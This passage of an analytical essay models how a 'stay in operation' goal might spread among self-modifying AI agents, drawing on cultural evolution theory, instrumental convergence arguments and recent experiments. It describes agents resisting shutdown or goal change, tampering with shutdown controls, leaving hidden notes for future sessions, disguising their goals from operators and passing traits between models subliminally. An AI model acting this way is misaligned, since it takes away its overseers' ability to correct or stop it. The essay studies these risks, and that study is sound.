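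The sum also determines how fast the population approaches 80%. Without selection, frequent rewriting halves the distance in two to three generations, while nearly exact copying takes about 554. A population that copies accurately could therefore stay far from the share its biases favour for a long time.

Selection also depends on how common the goal already is. Its effect contains the factor *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of agents with the goal. This factor is largest when half the agents have the goal and zero when none or all do. If 1% of agents have the goal, a 10% advantage adds about a tenth of a percentage point in a generation, while frequent rewriting adds nearly 20 points. Biased change is therefore most likely to outweigh selection while the goal is rare.

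With frequent rewriting, carriers would have to leave a third fewer successors than other agents to bring the goal down to half the population. With nearly exact copying, 0.15% fewer would be enough. Even if carriers left no successors, frequent rewriting would give the goal to a fifth of each new generation. Removing the carriers and checking whether the goal recovers could therefore test how it spreads.

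The goal's share holds steady at 74% because selection lowers it by about 2.1 percentage points in every generation and rewriting raises it by the same amount. Somebody who recorded only the share might conclude that agents were copying the goal faithfully.

A goal that selection favours can also die out because carriers lose it too often. Suppose that non-carriers never acquire the goal, and that carriers leave 10% more successors (*s* = 0.1) but lose the goal with probability *b*. The goal dies out if *b* is above about 9%, because (1 + *s*)(1 − *b*) is then below one. A related effect in biology is called survival of the flattest. Harris explains that a type with lower fitness can win if small mutations hardly harm it, while a fitter type keeps losing descendants to harmful ones. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

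Inaccurate copying does not always strengthen attraction. Miśta (2018), in *The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength of Cultural Attractors*, simulated different levels of accuracy and found that very unfaithful transmission can neutralise even strong attractors. In the two-type model, random errors weaken attraction by pulling the population towards an even split. If, on top of frequent rewriting, 30% of new files become so garbled that the line is present or absent at random, then without selection the goal settles at 61% instead of 80%.

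### Henrich and Boyd's objection

Sperber and other cognitive anthropologists argued that people transform ideas so strongly as they learn them that selection usually has little influence. Henrich and Boyd accepted the strong transformations for the sake of argument, but concluded that if there are several strong attractors, weak selection determines which one prevails.

Their example concerns beliefs about the Moon, on a scale from 0, where the Moon is a conscious being with feelings and intentions, to 1, where it is a big rock. People can hold mixed beliefs, for instance that physics governs the Moon's movement while its colour expresses its mood, but they find them awkward. Each learner picks another person, infers that person's belief, and shifts it towards the attractor, 0 or 1, on its side of a dividing line. People with beliefs closer to 1 are slightly more likely to be picked, perhaps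 because they are more successful.

In the simulation, 200 people started with beliefs spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1. The dividing line was at 0.6, so about 60% began below it, on the side of the conscious Moon. Learners moved half the remaining distance to their attractor each time, and a person at 1 was 5% more likely to be picked than a person at 0. At that rate, nearly everyone is close to one end within about five generations. Attraction then has little further effect, because a learner who picks a person at either end stays there.

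Henrich and Boyd show this by applying the Price equation twice, first to the two groups and then within each of them. The changes within the groups soon fade to nothing. What remains is the covariance between the groups' average beliefs and how often learners pick their members, which gives the standard equation for selection among discrete, copied types. The rock therefore wins in the end, although it began with a minority. At a 5% advantage per generation, it would take about 69 generations to go from 40% to 95%. (In a small population, chance can still carry everyone to the other attractor.)

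The argument also applies to sharecropping contracts in Illinois, which Henrich and Boyd discuss. In most communities there, landowners and farmers split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favor. Simple ratios are easier to think about than 1.38 to 3.13, which could make them attractors. If farmers with one kind of contract do a little better and others imitate them, that contract should spread, even though everyone who hears of an odd ratio rounds it to a simple one.

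In *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, Claidière and Sperber (2007) reply that this result depends on a deterministic view of attraction. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a learner always moves towards the attractor on the side of the person they learned from. In Sperber's original account, attraction was probabilistic, so some learners could move away from the nearer attractor or even cross to the other one. When Claidière and Sperber model attraction this way, the outcome depends on both attraction and selection.

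Their second criticism, which Acerbi and Mesoudi explain in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, is that the belief selection favours need not be an attractor. Suppose that a society particularly admires people with mixed theories of the Moon. If attraction is deterministic and strong, the population still ends up at one of the two extremes. Selection determines only which one, depending on which side of the dividing line the admired theory lies.

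Both positions can hold in the two-type model, under different conditions. Once the population has gathered at the two ends and nobody crosses between them, *a* and *b* are zero. The equation becomes *x*′ = *x*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *sx*), and any positive *s* takes the goal to 100%, which is Henrich and Boyd's result. If learners sometimes cross, the outcome again depends on how *s* compares with *a* + *b*, as Claidière and Sperber argue.

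Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "strong". For Henrich and Boyd, a strong attractor quickly pulls in the intermediate cases on its own side, so fewer people remain near the dividing line and crossing becomes less likely. In the two-type model, biased change is strong when many agents cross and more of them cross in one direction than in the other. Attractors that are stronger in the first sense therefore leave more of the outcome to selection.

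Suppose agents rewrite any ambiguous goal file as either "stay in operation" or "accept shutdown when asked". If they almost never change one of these clear instructions into the other, selection decides which becomes common, as Henrich and Boyd argue. But even fairly rare changes can outweigh selection if they favor one goal. For example, if agents with "stay in operation" leave 5% fewer successors, and agents are four times as likely to gain that goal as to lose it, it still holds a majority as long as agents without it gain it at least 3.3% of the time.

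Henrich and Boyd's argument also requires more than one attractor, as they say. If agents often add the line to files that lack it and never remove it, there is only one attractor. In the two-type model with *b* = 0, the goal then reaches 100% unless the carriers' disadvantage is larger than *a*. With *a* at 0.2, the goal would reach 100% even if carriers left 15% fewer successors.

### Learning from many predecessors, or from the best

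Two further models by Henrich and Boyd show that selection can work even when individuals copy inaccurately. In the first, each person holds one of two ideas, and learners misjudge which idea another person holds 20% of the time. If each learner consults one person, the population quickly approaches an even split, whatever the starting mix. If each consults ten people and adopts the idea that seems most common, the errors largely cancel out, so when everybody holds the same idea, only about 2% of learners acquire the other.

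Conformity of this kind can keep two populations different in the same environment. A successful idea can still spread, as in one of Henrich and Boyd's examples, where people who hold the idea are twice as successful and learners prefer successful people. But Henrich and Boyd accept that selection has to be about as strong as the remaining errors to produce cumulative adaptation, so very slight advantages are not enough.

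Their errors are symmetrical, so there is no attraction in the narrower sense. When errors are biased, the outcome can depend on how common a goal is at the start. Suppose each new agent reads ten old goal files. It mistakenly sees "stay in operation" in 20% of the files that lack it and misses it in 5% of the files that have it. It then writes the line if it seems to be in most of the ten, tossing a coin if it finds five. If each agent read only one file and copied what it saw, the line would spread to 80% of files. With ten, a population that starts without the line levels off at about 3%, but if the line starts in more than roughly 27% of files, it spreads to nearly 100%.

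Conformity can either block biased change or complete it, depending on the starting point. The causal matrices reproduce this effect when each type reduces the other's numbers. In Claidière and colleagues' conformity matrix, each item produces one item of its own type at each step and removes a tenth of an item of the other type. A type that starts with 55% of the population then takes over completely in twelve steps. In a population of agents, much would depend on whether each agent inherits its goals from a single parent or compiles them from many files.

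Henrich and Boyd's last model has a scale of skill instead of separate types. Everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person, but the typical learner ends up worse by an amount *α*. Learners also differ from one another, with a spread of *β*, and a few do better than the person they learned from. With *N* learners, average skill changes by:

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Biased change lowers skill in every generation, and learning from the best raises it. The outcome depends on population size, because a larger population is more likely to contain a learner who made a lucky mistake. With 1,000 learners, skill improves as long as *α* is less than about 7.5 times *β*. With a million, the limit is about 14.4 times *β*. Multiplying the population by a thousand less than doubles the bias that selection can overcome. Henrich used the same model to argue that a fall in population led Tasmanians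 to lose complex technologies over about 8,000 years.

In Mesoudi's simulations, too, selection works better in larger populations. Whether this would help an AI goal spread depends on what counts as skill. If agents inherit files from whichever agent completed the most work, a large population would favour goals that help with work, but it would not help a goal that has no effect on how much work agents complete. Agents might keep adding such a goal to every file, including the best one.

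### Is selection a kind of attraction?

A type can become more common because it produces more of itself, which is shown on the diagonal of the matrix, or because other types produce it. Claidière and colleagues treat selection as the special case in which only the diagonal matters. They expect selection's role in attraction to vary. For example, they expect reproductive success to matter more for the sounds of words than for their meanings, and less for recently borrowed words like "data" than for native ones.

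Acerbi and Mesoudi object to this broad sense because it would count conformity and learning from prestigious people as attraction, although researchers had studied both for decades under the name "cultural evolution". They prefer the narrower sense, and place preserving and transforming processes at opposite ends of a continuum. Mesoudi later drops the word "attraction" because it is ambiguous, and uses "biased transformation" instead. He thinks biased transformation and cultural selection are not mutually exclusive and do not form a dichotomy.

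Lewens also wants to combine attraction and selection, and compares culture with the development of organisms. An animal's body plan makes some variations easier to produce than others, and natural selection then acts on whatever variations appear, so biologists need to know about both. His main example is the way Tukanoan people in Amazonia process manioc, a poisonous root, to make it safe to eat. He argues that blind imitation alone can't explain how they arrived at such effective techniques, and that an explanation must also include their judgement and an attraction to fermented foods.

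Heintz and Claidière (2014) argue that an attractor model should replace selectionist models of culture. The two-type model supports this only in part, because a purely selectional model would badly mispredict the population that rewrites its files frequently but closely approximate the one that copies them nearly exactly. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, thinks the real problem for a unified Darwinian theory of culture is that cultural cases resemble the genetic one to different degrees. AI agents that use different software to pass on their goals would also vary in how closely they resemble the genetic case.

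Researchers also disagree about whether the narrower kind of attraction is new. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had already modelled "guided variation", in which people improve a practice by their own trial and error and then pass it on. Acerbi and Mesoudi consider this identical to attraction in the narrower sense. Morin disagrees because guided variation treats learning from others and learning on one's own as separate, whereas he thinks the same mental processes both preserve and transform traditions. The two-type model does not represent this difference, since *a* and *b* measure how often agents change a goal, not when or why. The difference would matter for predicting *a* and *b*.

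Even with agreed definitions, whether biased change outweighs selection can depend on what counts as a unit. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which people passed on a mixture of social and non-social stories. The social stories survived almost unchanged, while the others nearly disappeared. This looks like selection if each story is a unit, but if the unit is everything a person remembers, each person has transformed what they received. Similarly, an agent that keeps three lines of a five-line goal file has selected among the lines but transformed the file. Researchers therefore have to choose a unit before they can divide a change into the two terms of the Price equation.

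Both processes can also favour the same result. Eriksson and Coultas tested this with urban legends, in the only experiment Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of that explicitly compared the two. When participants retold the stories, disgusting details survived better than others. When participants could only choose which stories to read and pass on, without changing them, they again favoured disgusting content. Acerbi and Mesoudi think selection had the larger effect, because the less disgusting material had vanished completely by the end of the choice-only chains. That comparison is suggestive, but the two tasks differed in other ways, so it doesn't measure both effects on a common scale.

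Selection and attraction can therefore operate at the same time, but they compete as explanations of how much a particular goal has spread. Once somebody has fixed the unit, the period and the rule for assigning parents, the two terms must add up to the observed change, so a larger value for one means a smaller value for the other. The two explanations also imply different ways the outcome could have been changed. In the population that rewrites its files frequently, for example, carriers leave 10% fewer successors and the goal settles at 74%. Doubling the carriers' disadvantage would lower that to 64%, while halving the rate at which other agents acquire the goal would lower it to 52%.

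## Why would self-modifying agents arrive at the same instrumental goals?

In the two-type model, frequent rewriting spreads "stay in operation" because agents gain the line four times as often as they lose it. The model assumes that ratio, but a general argument about rational agents gives one reason to expect something like it. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so agents that think about how to reach their goals will tend to adopt it. This argument doesn't depend on copying, reproduction or culture. Boudry and Friederich set it aside as a separate route to self-preserving AI, because it would apply even to systems that natural selection had never shaped.

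### The argument from a chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His main example, which he explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) and again in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most wins, and this is enough to produce further goals:

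- If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it acts to prevent that.
- If someone changes its goal so that it also plays checkers, it will play less chess, so it resists the change.
- More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it tries to get both, if necessary by breaking into computers or robbing banks.

None of these steps depends on anything peculiar to chess.

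Omohundro expected self-modification to make agents more alike. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its resources travelling in circles, and others can exploit it. Evolution and markets tend to remove such irrationalities only when competitors are currently exploiting them. A system that examines its own design can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro therefore thought that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on the same architecture, and he later called rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. Despite the similar term, this differs from cultural attraction because each system gets there by modifying itself and would do so even if there were no others.

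This idea is usually called the instrumental convergence thesis, a name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve itself if its final goal extends some way into the future and it could help achieve that goal by still being around. It also has reason to keep its present final goals, because it is more likely to work towards them later if it still has them. Resources are useful because time, space, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, given good enough technology. Without that technology, or where rivals have already taken the available resources, trying to gather them may not be worth the effort.

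An agent whose job ends in ten minutes has little reason to stay in operation after that. Bostrom thinks that software agents that can duplicate themselves exactly may not care much whether any particular copy keeps running, as long as something continues to pursue the goal. Omohundro agrees that copies are a form of protection, but he expects each copy to keep protecting itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. If Bostrom is right, agents that copy themselves easily would be more likely to give themselves the goal "make sure this goal is pursued" than "stay in operation", and might accept shutdown once they had enough successors.

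### Instrumental reasoning as a factor of attraction

Neither author discusses goal files, so applying the argument to goal files is an inference. Imagine three agents that run the same weights. One maintains a database, one translates an archive, and one monitors a river's level. Each inherits a file that names only its job. When it writes a file for its successor, it considers what could stop the job from getting done. Shutdown is an obvious threat to all three jobs, so all three agents add a similar line about avoiding it. A fourth agent inherits the garbled line "stay in opposition" and corrects it to "stay in operation", because only that reading makes sense for an agent with a job to do. In the two-type model, such reasoning raises *a*, the rate at which agents gain the goal, and lowers *b*, the rate at which they lose it.

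Self-modifying agents can arrive at the same instrumental goals through a common cause, much as shared colour vision leads people to converge on focal red. The cause is partly the agents' ability to reason and partly their surroundings, where operators can switch agents off and nobody else finishes an interrupted job. This also resembles Buskell's motivational factors, since the agents have a reason to adopt these goals when they modify themselves.

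Agents might instead add the line out of habit. Language models learn from a great deal of text in which living things and fictional robots try to survive, and agents with the same weights would share any habit this produced. Both causes would be factors of attraction, but their effects would differ if circumstances changed. Suppose that a supervisor program restarts every stopped agent within a second, with its files intact. Being stopped would then barely set back an agent's work, so agents that reason about usefulness should stop adding the line, while agents that add it out of habit would keep doing so.

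### Copying, rebuilding and deriving

An agent can copy a goal that its predecessor stated, rebuild it from a partial clue, or derive it without one. The example based on Griffiths and Kalish's theorem covers all three cases if the clue's reliability varies. As before, A means that the predecessor's goals included staying in operation, and the prior probability of A is 0.8.

| Route | How often the clue is right | Chance of A if the predecessor held A | Chance of A if the predecessor held B | Where the share of A settles |
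|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 100% | 0% | Wherever it started |
| Rebuilding | 70% | 82% | 71% | 80% |
| Deriving | 50%, so it carries no information | 80% | 80% | 80%, after one generation |

(The analogy is loose in the last row. An agent that derives a goal asks what would be useful, whereas the agents in the example guess what their predecessor wanted.)

Rebuilding and deriving lead to the same final share, so the share alone isn't enough to tell them apart. They differ in how much the predecessor matters. The gap between the two middle columns is 100 percentage points for copying, about 11 for rebuilding and zero for deriving. In the two-type model, the same gap is 1 − *a* − *b*, because without selection the next generation's share is *x*′ = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*x*. For the population that rewrites its files frequently, this gap is 0.75.

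If the gap is zero, selection can't accumulate either. Suppose that 80% of new agents derive the goal, whatever their parents had. The share in each new generation is then 80%, whether carriers leave twice as many successors as other agents or none at all. Carriers may reproduce more, but their successors are no more likely than anyone else's to have the goal, so Lewontin's condition of inheritance fails. (If carriers also last longer, a head count at any one moment would still find more than 80%.)

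The third route is probably not cultural. When every agent derives the goal for itself, how common the goal was earlier doesn't help explain how common it is later, so the population isn't evolutionary in Claidière and colleagues' scheme. Similarly, people everywhere shelter from the rain, and explaining this doesn't require a theory of transmission. Pure derivation isn't attraction in the narrower sense either, because nothing is transmitted. If most agents arrived at self-preservation this way, cultural attraction theory would be right that copying wasn't needed, but individual reasoning would explain why the goal was common.

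Pure derivation is probably rare, though, because an agent inherits most of the premises it reasons from, including a final goal, the information that it has a job, and perhaps the fact that operators can stop it. When an inherited line does little more than trigger the successor's own reasoning, the process falls somewhere between rebuilding and deriving. The routes can also occur in sequence. For example, one agent might derive the goal and write it down, and its successors might then copy it for a hundred generations. Derivation would explain how the line entered the population, possibly many times, while copying or selection might explain why it is common.

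### Do final goals travel differently?

Bostrom argues that intelligent agents have reason to preserve their final goals but will routinely change their subgoals as they learn more. Although he doesn't draw this conclusion, his argument suggests that an agent writing a file for its successor has good reason to copy its final goal word for word, since a successor with a slightly different final goal would work towards something else. The agent has less reason to copy a subgoal such as "stay in operation", because the successor can work that out from the final goal and may be better placed to judge whether it still helps.

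Omohundro's predictions are consistent with this. He expects systems to state their goals explicitly, because their later versions will also modify themselves and will need to know what the changes are for. He also expects them to store their data redundantly and check it for errors, and he calls the utility function, which encodes what the system values, its most precious part. *a* and *b* would therefore be close to zero for final goals but could be large for instrumental goals. By the rule of thumb for the two-type model, selection would determine which final goals become common, and reconstruction which instrumental goals do.

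Selection among final goals can also make an instrumental goal common. Suppose half the agents maintain databases and the other half do a single short task for each client. Every agent copies its final goal exactly. The database agents always derive the instrumental goal "stay in operation", the others never do, and agents that act on it leave 10% more successors. After 24 generations, more than 90% of the population are database agents with that instrumental goal. No agent copied the instrumental goal directly, but successors always match their parents, so the transmission term of the Price equation is zero and the whole increase counts as selection. Selection explains why there are so many database agents, but each one aims to stay in operation because it derived that goal from its final goal.

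Several other things could weaken the asymmetry. Exact copying produces no new final goals, so people or other agents would have to supply them. Copying a whole file also takes little effort, and it preserves the instrumental goals along with the final one. An agent that hands its work to a less capable model has reason to spell out any instrumental goals that model might not work out for itself.

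Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would change its final goals: to win the trust of partners who can inspect them, to satisfy others who care what they are, to fulfill a goal about what kind of agent to be, or to free the storage used by a part of its goals that rarely matters. Omohundro mentions that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. The cases involving other parties seem most relevant to AI agents. If operators delete agents whose final goals look odd, agents have a reason to rewrite those goals in acceptable terms. If they all rewrite them in similar ways, final goals have attractors as well.

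A more basic objection is that rationality might not require agents to keep their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever being instrumentally irrational. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, so she loses the goal and stops on the second day. On their view she was never instrumentally irrational, because she pursued the goal for as long as she had it.

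In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it. Another pointed out that an agent whose goal is to maximise the total number of paperclips it makes over its lifespan can't become indifferent to paperclips without doing worse by its present standard. One of the paper's authors conceded that AI systems might well preserve their goals for such reasons, but maintained that these reasons depend on how a particular agent evaluates the future, whereas the convergence thesis is supposed to apply to any rational agent.

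The critics seem right about agents that judge the future by their present goals, but whether agents built from language models do this is an empirical question. If they don't, they have no special reason to copy their final goals exactly, and those goals could drift or be rebuilt like any others.

### Objections to the convergence thesis

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that Bostrom's definition combines. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. Thorstad would find more money useful for many purposes but still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. He mainly disputes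 a further claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Only the claim about pursuit has to be true for a goal to become common in a population. "Stay in operation" might help with every job, yet agents might leave it out of their goals because developers also trained them to accept shutdown. But an agent can also pursue the goal in modest ways, as most people pursue money, so Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe only partly apply to whether the goal becomes common.

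Thorstad also criticises mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who tried to show that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down or continue to one of three other lasting outcomes. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the agent ranks shutdown first only a quarter of the time. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With nine such states, the agent's favourite outcome lies in Dreamland three-quarters of the time, so by the same counting argument most agents would choose to retire there. Rejecting this conclusion because any sensible agent would treat the nine states as roughly the same means accepting that counting outcomes was a poor guide to begin with. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on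 the values it has, and that the number of other values it might have had shows little about how it will behave.

This seems a strong objection to predicting *a* by counting possible goals. Agents in a real population get their goals from training, operators and one another, and those sources could make self-preservation more or less likely than we would estimate by counting.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He assumes we know only that an agent maximises expected utility, not what its final goals are. On his definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose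 there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position. An agent that cares about achieving only one outcome prefers the second, where the chance of that outcome is 25% instead of 11%.

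Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting agents with many competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. A population of a thousand similar agents looks more like the second case. Staying in operation may still be easier to predict than gathering resources, at least when it involves no trade-offs. An agent that keeps running gives up no options if it can still bring about whatever stopping would have. The comparison is less clear once the agent has to compete for computing power.

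*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the objection that randomly selected desires produce only biases towards certain choices, not guarantees. It argues from premises about the persistence of agents, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. However, it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size doesn't yield a prediction. This is a serious limitation here, because even if we know that reasoning pushes agents towards adding a goal, we can't tell whether attraction or selection made the goal common without knowing how large *a* + *b* is compared with *s*.

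Some critics question the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support it. Heylighen argues that agents in the real world can't compute which actions best serve a fixed utility function, because there are too many possible outcomes. He thinks this rules out instrumental convergence. This limit would be a problem for Omohundro's ideal agent, but a language model can write "avoid shutdown" without computing a utility function. Heylighen also thinks that language models absorb human values from text, which lets them focus on what is relevant. If he is right, shared training matters more than instrumental reasoning as a cause of convergence, and cultural attraction could still occur.

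### Tests on current models

If agents reach these goals mainly because they are intelligent, then training that improves reasoning should make the goals more common. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 tasks to 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from the later stages of its training. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed this kind of instrumental reasoning.

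| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning to imitate example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing such reasoning and three started to. The rate also fell in a larger model in the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. The rate rose and then fell within a single course of training, so it doesn't seem to simply grow as models get better at solving problems. A population running an early version could therefore have a very different *a* from one running a later version.

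The absolute numbers are less reliable. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% near the peak. The tasks also raise the topic, so they measure what a model expresses when prompted. A model could recognise an incentive without mentioning it.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied what agents do during ordinary-looking work. They note that earlier tests found high rates of resistance to shutdown, but that follow-up work traced much of it to ambiguous instructions. Each of their seven tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent had to finish some analyses before its virtual machine shut down, and could ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In others, it could take credits from another team's budget, or leave hidden notes for its future sessions instead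 of using the approved handoff queue. Software checked the state of the system afterwards, so the results didn't depend on the agent's account of its reasons.

The researchers ran ten models three times on eight variants of each of seven tasks, for 1,680 runs in all. The agents took a shortcut of this kind in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, and three of the tasks accounted for 73. Blocking the official procedure had the biggest effect. When the agent could complete the task only by using the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

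The shortcuts became more frequent when the task required them, which is some evidence that they were instrumental. A habit of self-preservation wouldn't obviously depend on whether the official route was open. But the shortcuts were concentrated in two models, which counts somewhat against a thesis about intelligent agents in general and fits better with something particular to how those models were trained.

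A rate of 5% is low for a single run, but it could matter over many generations. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of agents without a self-preservation goal added one when they wrote a successor's file, and 1% of agents with the goal lost it. Without selection, the goal would reach half the population in 15 generations and settle at 83%. If 20% of agents with the goal lost it instead of 1%, it would settle at 20%. Neither test measured how often agents drop such a goal.

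## Does exact copying of software rule out cultural attraction?

Agents that rewrite their goal files may all add the same line, but a program can instead copy a file or a set of weights bit for bit and check that the copy is perfect. A goal copied this way stays the same because nobody changes it, so cultural attraction theory isn't needed to explain why it is stable.

Exact copying leaves only the selection term of the Price equation, and in the two-type model selection decides the outcome even when copying is only nearly exact. When one agent starts another on a copy of its own weights, the copied weights also connect the two through something like a germline, the line of reproductive cells that carries genes from parent to offspring. Human culture lacks this connection. Claidière and colleagues think folktales are a poor analogue of genes because nothing like a germline connects the version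 in one person's memory with the version in another's.

A model built on exact copying can leave out attraction. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the copies of an agent as a lineage in which every copy follows the same policy, although individual copies may act differently. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, and the lineage dies out if they all choose an action that the situation doesn't reward. Policies don't change during copying, so selection, rather than biased change, determines which ones persist.

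This objection is strong wherever agents pass on their goals by copying them exactly. But agents can also pass on goals in other ways, and two agents may use the same text differently.

### What each channel preserves

The following comparison is partly an inference from how the software works.

| Channel | What is preserved | What the receiver must interpret | Does the same goal result? |
|---|---|---|---|
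| Copied weights | Everything the model learned in training | The prompt it is now given | Usually, if the prompts match |
| Copied goal file | Every word | What the words require in its own job | Only if both agents read them alike |
| Summary of earlier context | Whatever the summary kept | Everything the summary left out | Often only roughly |
| Message in ordinary language | The wording, if the receiver keeps it | What the sender wants, and whether to adopt it | Only if the receiver accepts it |
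| Training on another model's outputs | Statistical patterns in the outputs | Nothing explicitly, since training adjusts its weights to fit them | Sometimes, and more reliably if both models share a base model |

Models with identical weights can express different preferences if their prompts differ. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, meaning they trained it further, to prefer wolves. During this training, the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, introduced the model as ChatGPT. When they tested the model with the same system prompt, 97.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" contained "wolf". When the prompt introduced it as Qwen, 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% without the fine-tuning. Copying those weights would copy a tendency to prefer wolves under one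 kind of prompt.

Copying a goal file preserves its words, but each agent still has to interpret them, just as a child learning the word "dog" has to work out what it means. One agent might read "stay in operation" as a reason to schedule backups, and another as a reason to evade its operators. Whether the goal was copied exactly therefore depends on whether we compare the text or what agents do with it.

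Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, face a similar choice about what to score when they apply the Price equation to the training of language models. If they score a written answer for flattery, the transmission term is zero because the answer's score stays the same when the model changes. The transmission term can be nonzero if they score the model's internal activity as it processes the answer, since that activity can change whenever the weights do.

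Something similar could happen to a goal file after an upgrade. Suppose that 1,000 agents all have the same file, and 10% of them read its line "stay in operation" as a reason to avoid shutdown. Each agent then starts one successor with an exact copy of the file but a newer model, and 40% of the successors read the line that way. The text is unchanged, but the share of agents that take it as a reason to avoid shutdown has risen by 30 percentage points, and the whole increase belongs to the transmission term.

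Summaries leave more room for reconstruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long jobs often has the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. A summary might shorten "stay in operation until the transfer finishes on Friday" to "stay in operation". If later agents copy that line exactly, they will preserve the error. How much a summary alters the original probably also depends on the instructions, since looser instructions have produced stronger attraction when language models pass text along a chain.

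An agent that receives a goal in a message can understand it perfectly and still refuse it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers a case in which one running copy of a model begins to pursue an ambitious long-term goal. That copy might pass the goal to other copies through persistent memory, shared context or training that continues during use, so the goal might have to arise only once. Copying would then explain how the goal spread. If many agents were already inclined to adopt the goal and needed only a hint, the message would act more as a trigger, much as hearing laughter makes people laugh.

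### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a trait from training data that never mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, as Nief and colleagues describe it, researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats.

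Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to be developed from the same base model. Later results are mixed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two students trained on the same million number sequences, which were written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The student that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The other student, a Llama model, named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting was run only once, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

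*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 teacher–student pairs. In some of those pairs, the two models differed in size, so they couldn't have started from the same weights. A preference can therefore pass between models without a shared starting point, though sharing one made the effect much stronger in the Qwen and Llama comparison.

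An ability can spread between versions of the same model without spreading to a different model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model that counted letters better than the original version. A student that began as the original Qwen model was trained on the teacher's answers to general instructions. In the more effective setup, its accuracy at counting letters rose by about 32 percentage points to 59.8%. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, no better than before. Direct training on letter counting brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

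*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a particular direction and can often make a trait appear. Part of that direction is specific to the model, and this part seems to connect the trait to unrelated data such as numbers. Traits that steering could not produce, such as a preference for raccoons or giraffes, didn't pass to students either. So what a student acquires depends on its own dispositions as well as on the data.

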